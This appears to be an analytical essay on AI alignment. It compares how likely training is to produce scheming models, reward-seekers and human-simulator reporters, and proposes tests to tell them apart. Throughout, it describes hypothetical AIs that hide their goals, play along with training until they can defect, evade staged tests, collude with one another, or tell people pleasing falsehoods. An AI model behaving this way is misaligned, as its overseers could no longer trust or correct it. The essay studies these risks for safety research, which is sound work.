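None of these experiments shows that training selected a schemer, or that simplicity determined which motive was selected. The o3 checkpoints became more sensitive to the grader, but a reward-seeker and a schemer would both respond this way while they believed the grader was watching. Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't distinguish between the two. They don't test for a long-term goal behind the interest in reward, or measure how many bits or parameters either motive would take.

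Mallen and Shlegeris point out that selection doesn't separate schemers from reward-seekers either. They turn to the same priors as the older arguments. Counting favours schemers, speed favours reward-seekers, and simplicity could favour both over a collection of narrow motives, since one general motive may need fewer parameters than many narrow ones.

They also describe how a schemer might turn into a reward-seeker. If a schemer only pursues reward in training, the circuitry for its other plans goes unused and may degrade. A network that has reward as its only goal would then be simpler. In this case a simplicity bias works against the schemer, because the comparison is between complete networks, not just their goals.

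Their model also leaves out some influences on an AI's motives. The most important, according to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, is that a capable AI may reflect on what it wants and change its mind. Developers also test AIs and retrain those that behave badly, which adds another round of selection. A schemer that hides its intentions may survive these tests more often than a reward-seeker that takes any reward on offer.

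That difference suggests how to tell them apart. Developers could credibly offer a model a high reward for some harmful act and say clearly that they will use the result to decide what to change. A reward-seeker should accept. A schemer should usually refuse, because accepting would risk its later plans. An aligned model should also refuse, so developers also have to test whether the model sides with its grader.

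| Candidate | Sides with the grader against developers | Accepts the openly harmful offer |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | No | No |
| Reward-seeker | Yes | Yes |
| Schemer | Yes, while the grader has power over it | Usually no |

A model that sided with its grader and refused the offer would be a candidate schemer, although it might instead have disbelieved the offer or learned a narrow rule against that harm. Even a confirmed schemer could have arisen because many long-term goals are possible, or because an early proxy happened to extend into the future. Hubinger's simplicity argument implies more specifically that schemers should become more common as the training objective gets more complicated. To test this, researchers would have to vary the objective's complexity while keeping the number and variety of environments the same, since variety may itself increase the pursuit of reward.

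## Differences that stop an argument from carrying over

A schemer needs a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, an understanding of how its training works, and a plan that connects the two. A human simulator needs none of these. An objection to the idea that networks have goals can therefore be a strong objection to the argument for schemers without applying to the argument for human simulators.

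### Do networks have goals?

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope object to what they call goal realism, the view that an AI's goal is a real part of it that explains its behaviour. They defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is only a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, a network learns many heuristics that different situations trigger, and people may find it useful to summarise the result as a goal. This matters for counting arguments because, if goals only summarise behaviour, training never picks a goal from the huge range that would make a model scheme.

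Arguments for scheming often describe a network with a "goal slot", whose contents can change while the machinery for achieving goals stays the same. Belrose and Pope expect this design to be inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, who points out that such a network has to keep information its current goal doesn't need, in case another goal needs it, and can't build in shortcuts that suit only the current goal. In practice, networks trained as a whole for one task generally do better than networks assembled from reusable parts.

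Even a system with an explicit inner objective might not pursue it as a schemer would. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for plans for an operation, scores each with a classifier that predicts malpractice lawsuits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If it considers enough plans, it will find ones that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating theatre and never operate. They see no reason for it to choose blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the classifier learned from ordinary plans and responds to the simple features that made some of them safe. But the example depends on a crude evaluator. A model that predicted the consequences of each plan would judge blackmail by its effects, and developers want models that can predict consequences.

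Their other argument draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog that snaps at a passing fly is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Either aim would have fed its ancestors equally well, so natural selection couldn't have favoured one over the other, and Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope follow another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, in replying that the frog has no aim precise enough for the question to have an answer. Evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training similarly only has to produce models that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

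This reply works only if both aims lead to the same behaviour. If someone rolls lead pellets past the frog, it will either snap at them or not. The direct translator and the human simulator give opposite answers when a thief fools the camera, and we can see that one answer is false without deciding what either reporter is "really" aiming at. Belrose and Pope accept that a goal can't change without behaviour changing in some possible situation. For a schemer, that situation is a real chance to defect. Goal reductionism therefore doesn't tell us which reporter training will produce, or whether it will produce a schemer, although it does undermine trying to find out by counting goals.

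Carlsmith had already acknowledged that the goal slot might not exist, because a model could be "messy", with its values, skills and habits tangled together. People are partly like this and may grab a cookie without having decided to, but they can also work out how to do an unfamiliar task. AIs that handle many kinds of task will need this ability too, and human history shows that messy minds can still seek power.

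Messiness may nevertheless make scheming harder. Carlsmith compares two applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and plans to donate his wages to animal charities, while Fred loves the work itself. Bob will probably do the job worse than Fred however hard he tries, because his compassion interferes. If a schemer's values and skills were similarly tangled, it might earn less reward than an aligned model.

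Scheming may also demand more goal-directedness than the training task does. AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, is flexible within the game but brittle in other ways. It would have to be much more goal-directed to play well as part of a long-term plan to gain power. This is a good reason not to worry about AlphaStar scheming, but a weaker one for an agent trained to carry out long projects, because that agent has to plan over long periods anyway.

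None of this counts against human simulators. A simulator is the kind of specialised circuit that Belrose and Pope expect networks to contain. They hold that virtually all AIs learn to mimic some distribution of training data, and point out that the language areas of a brain don't model language for the sake of a hidden objective. A reporter that mimics its labellers doesn't have a hidden objective either, but it will still say that the diamond is safe whenever its labellers would. A goal reductionist therefore has at least as much reason as anyone to worry about simulators.

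Until a model understands its training, a long-term goal lowers its reward whenever the model gives up something in the current episode for a later benefit. Carlsmith suggests using adversarial training in this period to remove such goals. A simulator has no such goal, and matching the labels never lowers its reward, so developers have no similar period in which to train it away.

A simulator has no reason to behave better during a test. If developers stage a theft that would fool their labellers, the simulator will give the wrong answer, whereas a schemer may recognise that a chance to defect is staged and decline it.

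### Errors in labels and errors in rewards

The arguments about simplicity, speed and counting all assume that the competing models do equally well in training. Labelling errors undermine this assumption, because the human simulator matches a labeller's predictable mistakes and the translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues call the simulator "in some sense the correct way to produce labels". We therefore have a reason to expect the simulator even if training wouldn't favour it over a translator that matched the labels equally well.

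Very few labelling errors might be enough to overturn a simplicity prior that favours the translator. Suppose each reporter assigns a probability of 99 per cent to one answer and 1 per cent to the other. Each wrong label that the simulator predicts then shifts the odds towards the simulator by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. If the prior favoured the translator by 50 bits, eight such errors would overturn it, even in a dataset of a million labels. If the prior favoured the translator by 10,000 bits, it would take about 1,500. Random errors don't have this effect, because the simulator can't predict them either.

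Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, partly because a method that favoured the translator with perfect labels would also favour it with slightly imperfect ones. They call the amount of error a method can tolerate its "margin of error". If developers could train an honest reporter with only 10,000 labels, they could tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000, but if they needed a billion labels, they might need an error rate of about one in a billion.

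They suggest several ways to get the rate that low. An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be wrong, and the labeller could decline to answer if the doubt remained. This would be fine as long as people could still answer enough questions with confidence. Developers could also look for the few labels that most affect the reporter's answers to questions on which the two candidates disagree, then recheck or discard them.

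Penalising only answers that are clearly worse than an alternative would also help, but this is difficult with forecasts. If the reporter gives the diamond a 10 per cent chance of staying in the room and it does stay, nobody can be sure the forecast was wrong. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling one future from the predictor and asking the reporter what happens in it.

Other writers have treated labelling errors as the main obstacle. According to Christiano and colleagues, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky seems tentatively optimistic about handling them in current systems but expects trouble with sufficiently powerful ones, because the best way to predict the labels will always involve the person who chose them. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that an AI that can predict both the truth and people's judgments should be able to point out fairly easily where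 the two differ.

The nearest equivalent for schemers is a flawed reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts that models will exploit flaws in their reward once they understand their own situation. Carlsmith quotes an example from the journalist Kelsey Piper, in which someone asks an AI whether it wants to help humans. The AI could give a simple, warm yes, or it could explain that it wants many things, some of which don't help humans, and that it can't put all its decision-making into words. A human rater would plausibly prefer the simple answer even if the complicated one were truer. Training would then penalise honesty, whatever the model's goals were.

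A flawed reward counts against an honest, aligned model in the same way that a wrong label counts against the translator. But it helps reward-seekers as much as schemers, because both work out what will earn reward and then do it. If a hundred such flaws shifted the odds against the aligned model by 660 bits, the odds between the reward-seeker and the schemer wouldn't change. So labelling errors favour the human simulator specifically, whereas flawed rewards favour a group of models that might consist almost entirely of reward-seekers. Anyone who expects schemers in particular still needs an argument about which models training favours when they earn the same reward.

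### The simulator and the sycophant

Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) distinguishes saints, sycophants and schemers, and the human simulator is closest to the sycophant. Hubinger describes sycophants in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* as models that would tell people falsehoods to convince them things were going well, but without an ulterior motive.

The resemblance isn't perfect because a simulator, unlike a sycophant, doesn't want anything, including approval. Its answers can also be unwelcome. If someone put a picture of an empty pedestal in front of the camera, the simulator would report that the diamond was gone even though it was still there.

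Carlsmith calls the corresponding class of models "reward-on-the-episode seekers", which care only about reward in the current episode. The time limit matters because a model that wants as much reward as possible over all time might play along now to gain power and get more reward later. Carlsmith counts that model as a schemer.

Hubinger's comparison may already have been between sycophants and schemers. Carlsmith objected that Hubinger's three classes (internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned) had no obvious place for reward-seekers. In a comment that Carlsmith prints, Hubinger replied that the most important case is training for human approval. In that case, Hubinger said, a model that points to human approval is the most plausible kind of sycophant, so "what I'm really comparing is the sycophant vs. the schemer". Hubinger added that this leaves out the saint. If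 that was the comparison, the talk's conclusion that schemers are simpler concerns which of two undesirable models training will produce, not how either compares with a model that has the goals its developers intended.

The closest parallel to the choice between reporters is the choice between an aligned model and a reward-seeker, instead of a schemer. One version of the simplicity argument still applies to this choice. The goal "get high reward in this episode" takes the same number of bits however complex the training objective is, while a full description of the objective gets longer as the objective becomes more complex. In the earlier invented figures, the aligned objective takes 10 bits per unit of complexity and the schemer's goal takes 1,000 bits. If the reward-seeker's goal takes 1,200 bits, it is simpler than the aligned objective above 120 units of complexity, compared with 100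 units for the schemer's goal.

But the argument from pointers doesn't carry over to reward-seekers. It favours schemers because training can produce whichever long-term goal is easiest to point at, whereas a reward-seeker's goal has to be reward. In Carlsmith's imaginary database of concepts, the training objective is entry 12,634 and reward is entry 35,364. Pointing to them takes 14 and 16 binary digits respectively, so the reward-seeker is slightly more complex than the aligned model. The entry numbers are only illustrative, but nothing in the argument implies that reward should come earlier in the database than the training objective.

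Hubinger and Carlsmith also partly disagree about how simple a goal reward would be. In the talk, Hubinger thinks a model is unlikely to care about the reward signal itself, since the signal is usually complicated to specify in terms of the model's environment. It might be the result of a mathematical function or the state of some transistors. A goal that involves people would probably be simpler, because the model already has concepts for them. Developers could also change the number stored in the computer without changing their instructions, which would expose a model that followed the number. Carlsmith agrees that models could care about different parts of the reward process, but doesn't see why predicting the next token should be a much simpler goal than getting reward.

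The speed argument changes more. A reward-seeker already aims to do well, so it doesn't have to decide to play along or check for a chance to defect. If it takes no more steps than the aligned model, a speed penalty can't favour the aligned model, however strong the penalty is. Caching makes no difference either, because the reward-seeker has no decision about playing along to store.

Carlsmith's "not your passion" argument also does not help the case for the aligned model here. It compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one who loves the work and one who does it for money to make paperclips. The first will probably stack them better. By the same reasoning, a model that cares directly about its task may outperform a schemer, but a model that cares directly about reward may too. Carlsmith finds the argument speculative and gives it little weight.

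The reward-seeker differs from the human simulator, which can be at a disadvantage on speed because it has to work out what a person would conclude. A reward-seeker might have the same disadvantage if people set its reward and predicting their verdict took more computation than doing the task well.

### How many ways there are to fail

There is roughly one human simulator for each model of a person that fits the labels. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic regularization to rule out stranger reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". A schemer, by contrast, can have almost any long-term goal.

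This freedom supports two arguments besides the counting and simplicity arguments. Carlsmith notes that training may come across a suitable goal by chance, and that some suitable goal is probably close to whatever goal a half-trained model already has. Someone who expects training to produce a human simulator can't use any of these arguments, and has to rely on features of the simulator itself, such as its short description or its ability to match flawed labels.

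But the freedom to have any goal also causes problems for schemers. Because reward doesn't hold a schemer to one particular goal, other influences on training could change its goal, an objection that Carlsmith first heard from Katja Grace, another AI researcher. The schemer then has less reason to play along with training, unless it would be content for AIs with other goals to gain power. A simulator's model of its labellers can drift only in details that the training questions never test, because other changes would make the simulator get answers wrong.

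Developers can also exploit the predictable way in which simulators fail. A reporter that does well in training but fails later will most likely give the answer a person would give. If one reporter gives an alarming answer that a person would not have given, developers should therefore believe it even if the other reporters disagree. Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering.

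If each of ten reporters had an independent 30 per cent chance of being honest, there would be a 97 per cent chance that at least one was. Real reporters would share a predictor and probably many labels, so their failures wouldn't be independent and the true chance would be lower. The method would also stop working if training rewarded reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another.

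A group of schemers wouldn't provide this kind of warning. Ten schemers with ten different goals would all behave well until they had a chance to defect, and they might then cooperate with each other.

### What training can change

In the simplest version of the vault problem, developers finish training the predictor before they add a reporter. Christiano and colleagues treat the two sets of weights as separate, and their penalties on complexity and running time apply only to the reporter. A schemer, by contrast, develops while training is shaping the whole model, including its concepts, planning and goals.

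Hubinger's objection that speed penalties are uncompetitive is less serious for reporters. A speed penalty on a whole model may make it less capable, but a penalty on only the reporter leaves the predictor as capable as before. But the reporter may still generalise badly, which would defeat the purpose of having one.

Training the reporter separately also makes it harder to dismiss a gap in description length as too small to matter. Carlsmith's 50 parameters are a negligible share of a trillion-parameter network. But if a reporter has only a million parameters of its own, and a translator needs 9,000 more than a simulator, the gap is 0.9 per cent of the reporter. If training favours simplicity because parameters are scarce, a gap of this size could noticeably affect the reporter's performance.

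When developers train a whole model, its concepts can change to suit the training objective. This helps the aligned model, because it will probably already have the concept its goal requires. A finished predictor's concepts are fixed. If developers train the predictor and reporter together, questions about diamonds may lead the predictor to form a concept of a diamond, which would make translation easier. But Christiano and colleagues think joint training would almost inevitably also lead the reporter to reuse the predictor's model of human behaviour. Joint training could therefore make either the translator or the simulator simpler.

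Developers may also have to keep retraining the predictor on more sophisticated plans. Each update could change what the predictor's variables mean, so a translator would have to relearn how to read them. The simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it could keep working with little change. Christiano and colleagues don't think repeated training affects their analysis. But if path dependence is high, the simulator might gain an advantage because it still works after each update.

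A language model that answers questions about its own knowledge is an intermediate case, because the same weights produce both its predictions and its reports. Its concepts can change during training, as a schemer's can, but that training can still produce a human simulator with no goals.

The table shows which problem each of six objections applies to.

| Objection | Applies to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
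| Indifference: a kind of model isn't likely just because it is numerous | Both | Any count needs a justified measure |
| Goal realism: networks may have no separate goals | Schemers | A simulator needs no goal |
| Small gap: the candidates' descriptions are almost equally long | Schemers, and some reporters | Reporters' gap is small only if both are pointers |
| Caching: storing a conclusion avoids a speed penalty | Schemers | A simulator has to assess new footage each time |
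| Lookup tables: a strong speed penalty favours stored answers | Both | Looking up an answer takes little computation |
| Labelling errors: the bad candidate fits the data better | Reporters | Flawed rewards help reward-seekers as much as schemers |
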